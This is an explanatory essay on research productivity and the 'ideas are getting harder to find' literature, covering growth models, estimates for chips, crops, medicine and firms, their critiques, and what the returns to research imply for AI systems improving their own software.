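# Are ideas getting harder to find, and does the pattern hold for AI software?

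## What does it mean for ideas to get harder to find?

Economists trace long-run growth in living standards to new ideas, such as better seeds, denser computer chips and faster algorithms. Since the 1990s, some have argued that ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that it takes more and more researchers to keep a technology improving by the same percentage each year. Moore's law is the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but chipmakers had to multiply their research staff to keep up that pace. Researchers have since asked the same question about AI software, where the answer matters more because AI systems could take over much of the research that improves them.

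Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin with a piece of accounting:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Ideas are getting harder to find when research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, falls. Suppose 100 plant breeders raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 400 breeders to get the same 2%. Yields are growing as fast as before, but research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Economists usually use an "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. An idea, in this usage, is a percentage improvement, so a steady flow of ideas gives steady exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title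 for their paper.

### Romer's constant workforce and Jones's objection

The best-known theory of growth through ideas, Paul Romer's 1990 model, assumes that research productivity does not fall. It rests on the observation that ideas are nonrival: once somebody has written a spreadsheet program, any number of workers can use it at the same time. Researchers benefit from this too, since old designs help them find new ones. Romer assumed this help is exactly proportional, so a researcher with twice as many designs to draw on produces twice as many new ones. Each researcher then adds a fixed percentage to the stock of designs every year, and a research workforce of constant size can sustain exponential growth forever.

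If each researcher raises productivity by a fixed percentage, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a country whose research workforce keeps expanding should see its growth accelerate. The economist Charles Jones tested this by counting the scientists and engineers in research in France, Germany, Japan and the United States (Jones 1995). The number rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s in the United States, and from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987 in Japan. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for, showed no clear trend in Germany or the United States and drifted down in France and Japan. Ideas cross borders, so comparing countries one by one might mislead, but pooling the four gives the same result because the research workforce rose in all of them.

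To repair Romer's model, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) kept most of its setting but dropped the exact proportion. In Jones's version, the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which ultimately limits how fast the number of researchers can grow. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth still comes from people who choose to do research, but a research subsidy raises the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate. The theory concerns the very long run, so population growth need not have driven most of the growth so far. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from rising education, better allocation of resources and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue forever.

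Other economists tried to preserve Romer's result with models in which a larger population works on a larger variety of products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and each product can improve at a constant rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that this requires variety to rise in exact proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, the number of researchers per product increases and growth accelerates again. If it rises faster, the number of researchers per product falls and long-run growth again depends on population alone. Because of this dispute, later work turned to single technologies, where extra products cannot account for the extra researchers.

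### The idea production function

Jones's equation works for a whole economy or for one technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey from the research organisation Epoch AI, treat it as the standard form. With E for research effort, it is:

growth rate of A = theta × E^lambda × A^(−beta)

A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip or the factor by which better algorithms have cut the computation a task needs. Theta is a scaling constant that accounts for the choice of units and the general fertility of the field.

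Lambda measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If lambda is 1, doubling the team doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.5, doubling the team raises the speed by only about 41%, because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

Beta measures how much a technology's past progress slows its further growth, an effect usually called "fishing out". At beta = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given team can achieve. Romer's model sets lambda to 1 and beta to 0.

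A beta above zero means that the same research effort produces slower percentage growth as a technology improves, but the absolute gains can still rise. Suppose beta is 0.5 and a team adds 10 units a year to a technology at level 100. Once the technology reaches 400, the same team adds 20 units a year. Earlier discoveries have helped the team double its absolute gains, but the technology's growth rate has fallen from 10% to 5%. Past discoveries make the absolute gains smaller only if beta is above 1, which is where Jones's reading of the aggregate US data puts the economy.

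Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and a draw counts as a breakthrough only if it beats the best technique so far. An earlier version, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, explains that the distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes, so breakthroughs become rarer as the best technique improves. After 1,000 draws, a field needs another 1,000 for an even chance of a new best.

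Kortum also shows that steady growth requires a Pareto distribution, which has a thick upper tail where the chance of exceeding a level A falls as A^(−k). Breakthroughs then arrive at a rate proportional to E × A^(−k), and each is on average the same percentage improvement. This matches the idea production function with lambda equal to 1 and beta equal to k, so a thinner tail means a higher beta. For simplicity, Kortum left out any effect by which one discovery improves the odds of the next, which would lower beta. As another reason to expect fishing out, Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors file their first patents at later ages and work in larger teams, which is consistent with people having to learn more before they reach the frontier.

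### Growing effort and constant effort

The ratio lambda / beta decides most of what follows. Its name is the returns to research effort, or r.

Suppose that effort grows at a constant rate. For A to grow at a constant rate too, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay put, so the push from extra researchers must exactly cancel the drag from fishing out. E^lambda grows at lambda times the growth rate of effort, and A^(−beta) shrinks at beta times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives:

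growth rate of A = r × growth rate of E

The path is stable. If A grows faster than this rate, the drag outweighs the push and growth slows, and if A grows more slowly, growth picks up. On the path, each doubling of effort brings r doublings of the technology. Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort here, so each doubling of cumulative effort also brings r doublings of the technology.

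Now hold effort constant. Multiply both sides of the idea production function by beta × A^beta. The left side becomes the rate of change of A^beta, by the chain rule, and A drops out of the right side:

rate of change of A^beta = beta × theta × E^lambda

If E is fixed, the right side of the equation is constant, so A^beta grows linearly with time. A then rises as a power of time, and in the long run its growth rate falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. A never stops growing, because the equation sets no upper limit on it.

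Two hypothetical technologies illustrate this. Both have lambda = 1, but one has r = 0.3, so its beta is about 3.3, and the other has r = 1.2, so its beta is about 0.83. Each technology is at level 1 today and has been on its steady path, with effort growing 10% a year, compounded continuously. From now on, effort either keeps growing at 10% or stays at today's level.

| | r = 0.3 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
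| Growth rate while effort grows 10% a year | 3% | 12% |
| Level after 30 more years of growing effort | 2.5 | 37 |
| Growth rate after 10 years of constant effort | 1.5% | 6% |
| Growth rate after 30 years of constant effort | 0.75% | 3% |
| Level after 30 years of constant effort | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The high-r technology does far better in every row, but even with an r above one, its growth slows once the workforce stops growing. It slows by the same proportion as the low-r technology's, halving in ten years and falling to a quarter in thirty.

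In the growing-effort case, both technologies improve at a constant rate while effort rises 10% a year, so research productivity falls 10% a year in both. The two therefore can't be distinguished by research productivity alone. A steep fall may occur because the field yields little improvement for additional research, or simply because research effort is growing fast. Telling which requires comparing the growth in effort with the growth in the technology.

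### When the technology does the research

So far A has had no influence on E, because people did the research. Things change if the technology supplies the effort. The standard example comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion piece to the survey. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and that they run on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting that into the idea production function leaves, up to a constant:

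growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda − beta)

The sign of the exponent determines whether progress slows or accelerates. Each improvement lowers the growth rate if lambda is smaller than beta (r is below 1) and raises it if r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and growth stays exponential with no outside help.

In this loop, the two invented technologies start with growth rates of 3% and 12%. With r = 0.3, the first doubling takes about 58 years and the second about 290. With r = 1.2, the first takes about 5.5 years, the second 4.9 and the third 4.3. Each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, so the intervals add up to a finite sum, and the equation has A becoming infinite after 50 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. No real technology becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but it describes acceleration up to that point.

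Ideas get harder to find throughout the r = 1.2 case. Its beta is 0.83, so each doubling of A cuts what a single researcher achieves by about 44%. The same doubling also gives the field twice as many researchers, and at 56% of the old productivity they make progress at 112% of the old speed. Beta above zero is therefore compatible with r above one, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Much confusion about AI progress comes from conflating the two.

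The threshold of r = 1 is specific to this loop. Erdil and colleagues also analyse an economy that reinvests its output in capital, which then does the research. The threshold there is r + alpha = 1, where alpha is the exponent on capital in production, so if alpha is one third, the threshold for r is two thirds. The threshold also depends on how technology is measured. Using the square of A instead of A doubles all the technology's growth rates, which doubles r without changing anything in the world. Comparing r with 1 is therefore meaningful only if A measures the quantity that feeds back, which in Epoch AI's example is the amount of research labour that a given stock of chips can supply. An r for the cost of training a model, or for the amount of data it needs, is only a rough proxy.

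Epoch AI cautions that thinking is the only research input in the loop, but software researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If better software does not greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need, a fixed stock of chips will hold back progress, and an r above 1 will overstate the case for acceleration.

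## Has research productivity fallen across the economy?

The broadest test is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2020), which compares research effort with progress in the whole US economy and in computer chips, farming, medicine and individual companies. Research productivity fell in almost every case, usually by between 3% and 10% a year. The returns to research effort, r, vary much more, from about 0.14 for corn yields to about 5 for chips, and are about 0.3 for the whole economy.

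### Counting researchers by what they cost

Few companies report how many people work on a given product, and research also takes equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that income is $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $100 million a year counts as 1,000 effective researchers, regardless of how much of the money goes to equipment.

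Adjusting research spending for inflation alone would not be enough. If a country always puts 3% of its income into research, its research spending rises as it gets richer, even after inflation. Growth per dollar would then fall even if Romer were right that a fixed number of people could sustain steady growth. Dividing by wages, which rise along with income, removes this effect. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, who presumably earn less.

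Dividing research spending by the average graduate wage probably exaggerates the growth in research effort. As more people went to college, the average graduate probably became less exceptional, so pay for a graduate of the same ability rose faster than the average. In the online appendix to the published paper (2019), Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point faster each year, and again with GDP per person in place of the wage. Either change slows the decline in research productivity by roughly one percentage point a year, but the decline is still clear almost everywhere.

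*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research output by the growth rate of whatever the research aims to improve, not by the number of patents. The choice matters because *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that patents per researcher have risen.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" looks at single fields because national figures could hide constant research productivity within each product if the variety of products is growing. But single fields can mislead in the opposite direction. Research productivity may fall in steam power, then in electricity, then in semiconductors, while the economy keeps finding new fields to replace them. Studies of one field at a time would miss this, but national figures would show it as steady research productivity.

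Both tests could still miss a case in which research on existing products absorbed all the extra researchers, while a fixed number of people kept inventing entirely new products at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues concede that this is possible but think it unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which the number of people inventing new products stays the same as the population grows.

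### The whole economy

For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure output as growth in total factor productivity, averaged by decade since the 1930s. They measure input as investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which are mostly research and development but also include software, books, music and films. They find that effective research grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the growth in research effort, and slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

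Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when growth rebounded by more than research did, and then fell again. From the 1960s to the 2000s it dropped by a factor of eight. At a decline of 5.1% a year, it halves every 13 or 14 years, so the country has to double its research effort about that often to keep growing at the same rate.

The spending measure counts films and music as research, which is questionable, but other measures give much the same answer. In the appendix, the number of full-time researchers in the United States rises about as fast as the spending measure. Ideas also come from abroad, and the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and the mid-2010s. Counting them makes the fall in research productivity at least as large.

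### Moore's law, step by step

Chips are the case people quote most often, and the calculation is short. The output is the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. In continuous terms, that is a growth rate of:

ln 2 / 2 years ≈ 0.35, or 35% a year

Bloom and colleagues treat the rate of Moore's law as constant from 1971 to 2014. If it has slowed in recent years, research productivity has fallen more steeply than they estimate.

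"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research input as the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, it counts only a share of spending, based on how many of the company's patents concern semiconductors. It also includes early leaders that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971, so a sample of only today's famous firms would have missed most of the early spending and made its growth look far too fast.

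After division by the skilled wage, effort in 2014 was a little over 18 times its level in 1971. If effort in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity was:

1971: 35% / 1 = 35%

2014: 35% / 18 ≈ 1.9%

So research productivity fell by the same factor of 18. Over 43 years, that is an average decline of ln 18 / 43, or about 6.7% a year. The reported figure is 6.8% because the exact factor is slightly above 18. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years.

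The size of the fall depends on whose research counts. Scaling each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents gives a factor of 8 instead of 18. Counting only Intel gives 347, mostly because Intel's budget was so small at the start. The blog Nintil reworked the published data using only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply chipmaking tools. Their spending grew 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, equivalent to about eight times as many effective researchers. Adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages gives nearly the same result. The blog's author was sceptical about grouping chip designers with manufacturers, but concluded that no plausible selection of firms would make research productivity constant.

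### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measure research output for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the growth of average yields on US farms between 1969 and 2009, smoothed to remove the effects of bad weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year. The input is public and private research spending on each crop. The narrow measure of spending counts only research on breeding and genetic modification, and the broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

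| Crop | Growth in effort, seeds only | Fall in research productivity | Growth in effort, with crop protection | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none: it rose |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

Yield growth slowed for crops such as corn and wheat, where research productivity fell by more than research effort grew. Cotton yields, by contrast, grew faster towards the end of the period. With crop protection included, research on cotton grew so little that research productivity rose by 1.3% a year, the only increase over the whole period in the study's main results.

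Counting only seed research, rather than seed and crop protection research together, also makes a large difference for the other crops. For corn, seed research grew four times as much as the combined total, so measured research productivity fell about four times as much. The combined measure is the more natural match for yields because they depend on both kinds of research.

### Drugs and disease

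Drug development shows the same pattern with a different measure of output. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year had no strong trend between 1970 and 2015, while the industry's effective research grew ninefold. Bloom and colleagues count approvals because measuring output as the percentage they add to the stock of existing drugs would make research productivity fall even faster. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered. By 2014 it had fallen fivefold overall, or about 3.5% a year. A count treats minor and major drugs alike, so the study also measures medical progress by the years of life it saves.

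Life expectancy does not grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so for medicine a constant flow of ideas means a constant number of added years. The years of life that progress against a disease saves are the product of three quantities:

years saved = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

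Data on research spending by disease are hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues count the papers on each disease in the medical database PubMed, and separately those that report clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, trials on all cancers grew 14-fold, and research productivity, measured as years of life saved per trial, fell by a factor of 4.8. For breast cancer, trials grew 16-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 23. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, trials grew 24-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 25. Counting all papers instead of only trials gives smaller declines, by a factor of 8.2 for breast cancer, 5.3 for heart disease and only 1.2 for all cancers.

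This is the weakest part of the evidence. Papers are a rough measure of effort, since researchers can publish more papers about the same amount of work. The 1.2-fold fall for all cancers amounts to 0.6% a year, and it becomes a small rise if lambda is set to 0.75 to allow for some duplication among researchers. In both cancer series, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

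### Firms in three countries

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual, and research per firm could be constant even as total research grew, if the number of firms kept rising. Bloom and colleagues check both possibilities using Compustat, a database of the accounts of publicly traded US companies. They compare each firm's research spending with its growth in sales, stock market value, employment and sales per worker, using averages for each decade since 1980. Of the roughly 15,000 firms that reported research spending, 469 had enough sales data to follow across three decades. On average, these firms' effective research rose by a factor of 3.8, while their research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, or 11.1% a year.

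Across all the measures and periods, research productivity falls by an average of about 9% a year, but individual firms vary widely. About 12% of the 469 firms saw it rise, and only 4.3% saw it stay roughly constant, changing by less than 1% a year in either direction.

The main sample leaves out any decade in which a firm shrank, on the reasoning that shrinkage does not come from innovation. Because this could bias the result, another test keeps those decades and sets any growth rate below 1% to 1%. The sample doubles to 986 firms, and research productivity still falls by a factor of 7.9. The main sample also contains only public companies, which are larger than most. The published version adds a check on about 1,300 manufacturers from the US Census. According to the appendix, the Census data cover private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones.

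The same method gives similar results abroad. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied it to three decades of firm-level data from China and Germany and found declines in both. A later essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2023), reports declines of 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% in China. At these rates, research productivity halves in about 13 years in Germany and three in China.

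Germany's figure is almost identical to the 5.1% for the US economy, but it is better compared with the figure for American firms, whose research productivity fell faster. Chinese firms expanded their research very quickly during these decades, and rapid growth in effort lowers research productivity whatever the value of beta, so China's figure does not show that ideas are several times harder to find there. Much of the Chinese research probably also went into catching up with foreign technology, which may get harder as the gap closes even if new ideas do not get harder to find.

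### From falling productivity to returns

To separate the difficulty of a field from the growth of its workforce, Bloom and colleagues estimate beta, the fishing-out parameter. They set lambda to 1. Research productivity is then proportional to A^(−beta), so it falls at beta times the growth rate of the technology. For chips:

beta = 6.8% / 35% ≈ 0.2

With lambda at 1, r is 1 / beta. The table converts the beta estimates to r, using research on seeds alone for the crops and the three-decade sample for firms. It omits drugs and diseases because their output is not measured as a percentage growth rate, so a beta for them would depend on the units.

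| Field | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | Beta | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Firms: sales | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
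| Firms: stock market value | three decades | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms: employment | three decades | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms: sales per worker | three decades | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The US economy figure of 3.1 is from the published version, and the 2017 draft had 3.4. At r = 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises total factor productivity by about 25%. Doubling research on corn seeds raises corn yields by about 10%.

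Chips have by far the highest r in the table even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. The transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Each doubling of the count made the next one only slightly harder, lowering research productivity by about 13%, but 21.5 doublings together cut it by a factor of 18. In the economy as a whole, doubling total factor productivity lowers research productivity by almost 90%, but that doubling takes decades.

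Research on corn grew 7.8% a year, close to the 6.8% for chips, and research productivity fell steeply in both fields. But chipmakers got growth of 35% a year, while corn breeders got about 1.4%. The fall in research productivity mostly tracks how fast research budgets grew, while r depends on how much growth those budgets produced.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand explains why companies spent so much on chip research while its productivity was falling quickly. Computers are useful in almost every industry, so denser chips were worth paying for even though each gain in density took more researchers.

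### How firm the estimates are

Setting lambda to 1 is a strong assumption because it rules out duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues defend it partly because their spending measure already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and partly because economists have not agreed on a better value. With lambda at 0.75, research productivity in chips falls 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and beta drops to about 0.15.

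Lowering lambda barely changes r, which is now 0.75 / 0.15, still about 5. When a technology grows at a steady rate, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it doesn't depend on lambda. For the US economy, where growth slowed somewhat, r changes from 0.32 to about 0.30. It would be a mistake to keep the beta from the table and multiply 1 / beta by a lower lambda, because the lower lambda changes beta too.

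Other choices change the estimates more. Under the two alternative wage series in the appendix, beta for the US economy is 2.5 or 2.6, which puts r at about 0.4. For chips, r depends on the list of firms, ranging from about 2.5 for Intel alone to about 7 for the narrowest count of research. Nintil's list implies about 3.3, since density doubled ten times while effort doubled three times. Under all of these choices, r stays above 1 for chips and well below 1 for the whole economy.

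The firm-level values near 1 are harder to interpret. Sales can grow because of advertising, a merger or a rival's failure, and the main sample includes only decades in which firms grew. Sales also don't measure progress in a specific technology, as crop yields and transistor counts do, so these values are weak evidence of how hard it is to improve any particular product.

Part of the gap between chips and the rest comes from the measure of progress. Doubling the number of transistors does not double a chip's value to the person using it. The appendix also estimates beta from total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry, which counts the value of what the industry produces. This gives a beta of 0.3 under either alternative wage series, and an r of about 3. For US agriculture as a whole, the same approach gives an r of about 0.6 if only American research counts, and under 0.4 if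 research worldwide does.

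## Is the measured decline real?

The most detailed criticism of this evidence came from outside academic economics. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, reworked the published data and concluded that no existing measure of innovation is good enough to settle the question. Bloom and colleagues wrote a short reply, which the critics included as an appendix. Some of the disputed points would change only one estimate. Others concern what the falling figures mean, and economists have since pursued several of these.

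### Flaws in the measurements

Bloom and colleagues measure progress against cancer by the death rate among people who have it, but progress against heart disease by the death rate in the whole population. A fall in the number of people developing the disease therefore counts as research progress for heart disease but not for cancer. According to a note in the published code, cancer deaths rose between 1975 and the early 1990s, probably because people who no longer died of other causes lived long enough to get cancer. Either method is defensible, but using both makes the results for the two diseases hard to compare.

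Weeds and pests evolve resistance to chemicals, so crop yields would fall if research stopped. Guzey and colleagues argue that much of the research may go into keeping yields from falling. Farmers would still need more research for each extra bushel, so the measured decline would be real, but upkeep would be the cause rather than a shortage of new ideas. The idea production function has no term for upkeep, and a technology that doesn't decay, such as an algorithm, would not need upkeep.

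The criticism of total factor productivity is more serious, because the estimate for the whole economy depends on it. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Applied literally, the method of Bloom and colleagues would give negative research productivity for those years, as if technology had gone backwards. They average over decades, which smooths out a recession, but some declines last much longer. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Total factor productivity also leaves out most of the value of free products. For example, Wikipedia lowered measured output by replacing paid encyclopedias.

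Chips, crops and drugs avoid this problem because researchers can count transistors, bushels and approvals directly. But these cases don't show whether new fields appear fast enough to make up for the decline in old ones, as Nicholas Bloom has acknowledged in an interview. The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger for particular technologies than for the economy as a whole.

### Percentages or fixed steps

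Guzey and colleagues calculate research productivity for Moore's law assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage. Chips gained about 1.2 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity on this measure rose about 64,000-fold. If each idea adds a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period.

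A slower technology makes the effect easier to see. Suppose 100 researchers add 2 units a year to a technology that starts at 100.

| Year | Level | Units added per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 50 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 100 | 300 | 2 | 0.67% |
| 150 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |

Each researcher achieves as much in year 150 as in year 0 when progress is measured in units, but research productivity measured in percentages has fallen by three quarters.

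Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity grows by a constant amount each year. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, he used British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890 onwards, and found that US productivity has followed a straight line for about 90 years. The size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If the pattern continues, living standards will keep rising but growth rates will gradually fall towards zero. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that a statistical comparison favours the straight line for the United States even when the comparison starts out strongly weighted against it.

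The finding that TFP grows linearly is disputed. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique in which exponential growth fits the longer record better. According to the critique, a straight line fits recent decades well mostly because of how the models treat random errors. A line that steepens every century or so is also hard to tell from an exponential curve.

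Even if Philippon is right, the choice of scale explains only part of the fall. US research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so if productivity rose by the same amount each year, the gain per researcher still fell 23-fold, compared with 41-fold in percentage terms. The growth rates that Bloom and colleagues use imply a smaller fall in the absolute gain per researcher, of about 13-fold. Growth slowed from 1.82% a year to 1.01%, but the level of productivity was about three times higher, so the yearly gain rose by about three quarters.

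The choice of scale reverses the result only where beta is below 1, as it is for chips. Beta is 2.5 or more for the US economy and for seed research on the four crops, so the gain per researcher shrinks on either scale.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the scale changes from field to field. Bloom and colleagues count added years of life in medicine but percentage growth for crops, although crop yields also rise in a straight line. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentages because sustained percentage growth is what has raised living standards. They add that if even straight-line progress takes exponentially growing research, exponential progress must be harder still.

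That reply is sound, and straight-line growth would imply a worse problem than the standard theory does. With beta fixed and research effort growing steadily, productivity growth should settle at a constant rate. At the 4.3% a year that US research effort has grown, half of any deviation from that rate should disappear in about 16 years. If the growth rate instead kept falling for 90 years, the problem would be getting steadily worse.

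### Who counts as a researcher

Research effort may have grown less than research spending suggests. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could wipe out the 18-fold growth in chip research:

- Counting only research on semiconductors reduces it to 8-fold, a figure that Bloom and colleagues report themselves.
- If half of that went into products where density matters little, such as sensors, solar cells and power supplies, 4-fold growth remains.
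- If the best engineers left for software, and the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, there is no growth at all.
- If older and more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard, effort has halved.

Only the first adjustment rests on data about the firms, and even the critics think it implausible that effort stayed constant. Under the last adjustment, each researcher still achieves less, and only the explanation changes. Nintil had a similar suspicion about Intel, which raised its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD raised its spending 2.4-fold. AMD's processors later improved much faster, although AMD was catching up and had TSMC make its chips. But effort still rose eightfold on Nintil's narrower list of firms, which leaves out Intel.

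The argument about talent is harder to dismiss. Dividing research spending by a wage corrects for ability only if better researchers earn proportionally more, and pay varies far less than talent. In 1976, shortly before co-founding Apple, Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, while the average male graduate earned about $20,500. Suppose ten brilliant chip designers leave for software, and their employers replace them with a thousand ordinary ones, each paid a fifth as much. Spending would rise 20-fold, but progress might not speed up at all.

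Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, try to measure this dilution. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the most able went in first, average ability must have fallen. They infer ability from earnings because it can't be observed directly. They assume that people who switch between research and other graduate jobs have the least to gain from staying. In research, the switchers earned about 6% less than those who stayed, which suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. The spread of researchers' earnings also widened as more people went to college, which is what we would expect if the newcomers were less able.

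In their model, average ability fell 49% between 1960 and 2017, mostly because college education expanded. This part of the decline should stop once the share of workers in research stops rising, whereas fishing out continues for as long as the technology improves. Earlier studies attributed the whole decline to fishing out. Separating the two effects makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which adds about half a percentage point to annual growth in a standard model.

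A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. That is close to the one percentage point a year that Bloom and colleagues allowed for in a test in their appendix, and most of the decline remained after that allowance. The estimate also assumes that earnings track ability and that log ability follows a bell curve. If pay understates the gap between the best researchers and the rest, as Wozniak's salary suggests, the true dilution could be larger.

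### Finding ideas or making use of them

Teresa Fort and four co-authors question whether slower growth means that ideas are getting harder to find. If firms find as many ideas as before but gain less from them, sales and productivity will grow more slowly even though research has not become less productive. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they match US patents to Census Bureau records of American firms from 1977 to 2021 to study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth.

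In the first step, patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among publicly traded firms, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.6% more at the end. Patent counts are a crude measure because the standards for granting patents can change, so Fort and colleagues also count citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures ended higher per research dollar than they began, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then dropped back.

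The second step has not weakened either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and the association was stronger in the 2010s than in the late 1970s. The growth that firms' own patents do not account for declined, especially after 2002. The paper suggests that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large companies are better at shutting out competitors. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, another Census working paper, offers a compatible explanation for manufacturing. Returns to firms' own research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but research became obsolete sooner and rivalry over technology increased.

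However, more patents per researcher are consistent with a beta above zero. If beta is between 0 and 1, each researcher finds more new ideas as the stock grows, but adds a smaller percentage to it. For research productivity to stay constant, as Bloom and colleagues define it, the growth rate of the patent stock would have to rise as fast as research effort. Fort and colleagues report that this rate has risen in aggregate, with large swings, but they acknowledge that the increase in patents they find at the firm level does not guarantee faster growth in the stock.

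The two accounts lead to different expectations about AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, points out in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that a large supply of AI researchers is the right remedy if researchers are finding less, but will help the economy much less if firms are struggling to turn ideas into growth. The dispute matters less for the technologies themselves, because trouble selling better chips can't explain why each doubling of the transistor count takes more people.

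### The burden of knowledge

Research productivity could fall even if good ideas were not running out. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. People respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams. These responses would explain the trends in his data on inventors.

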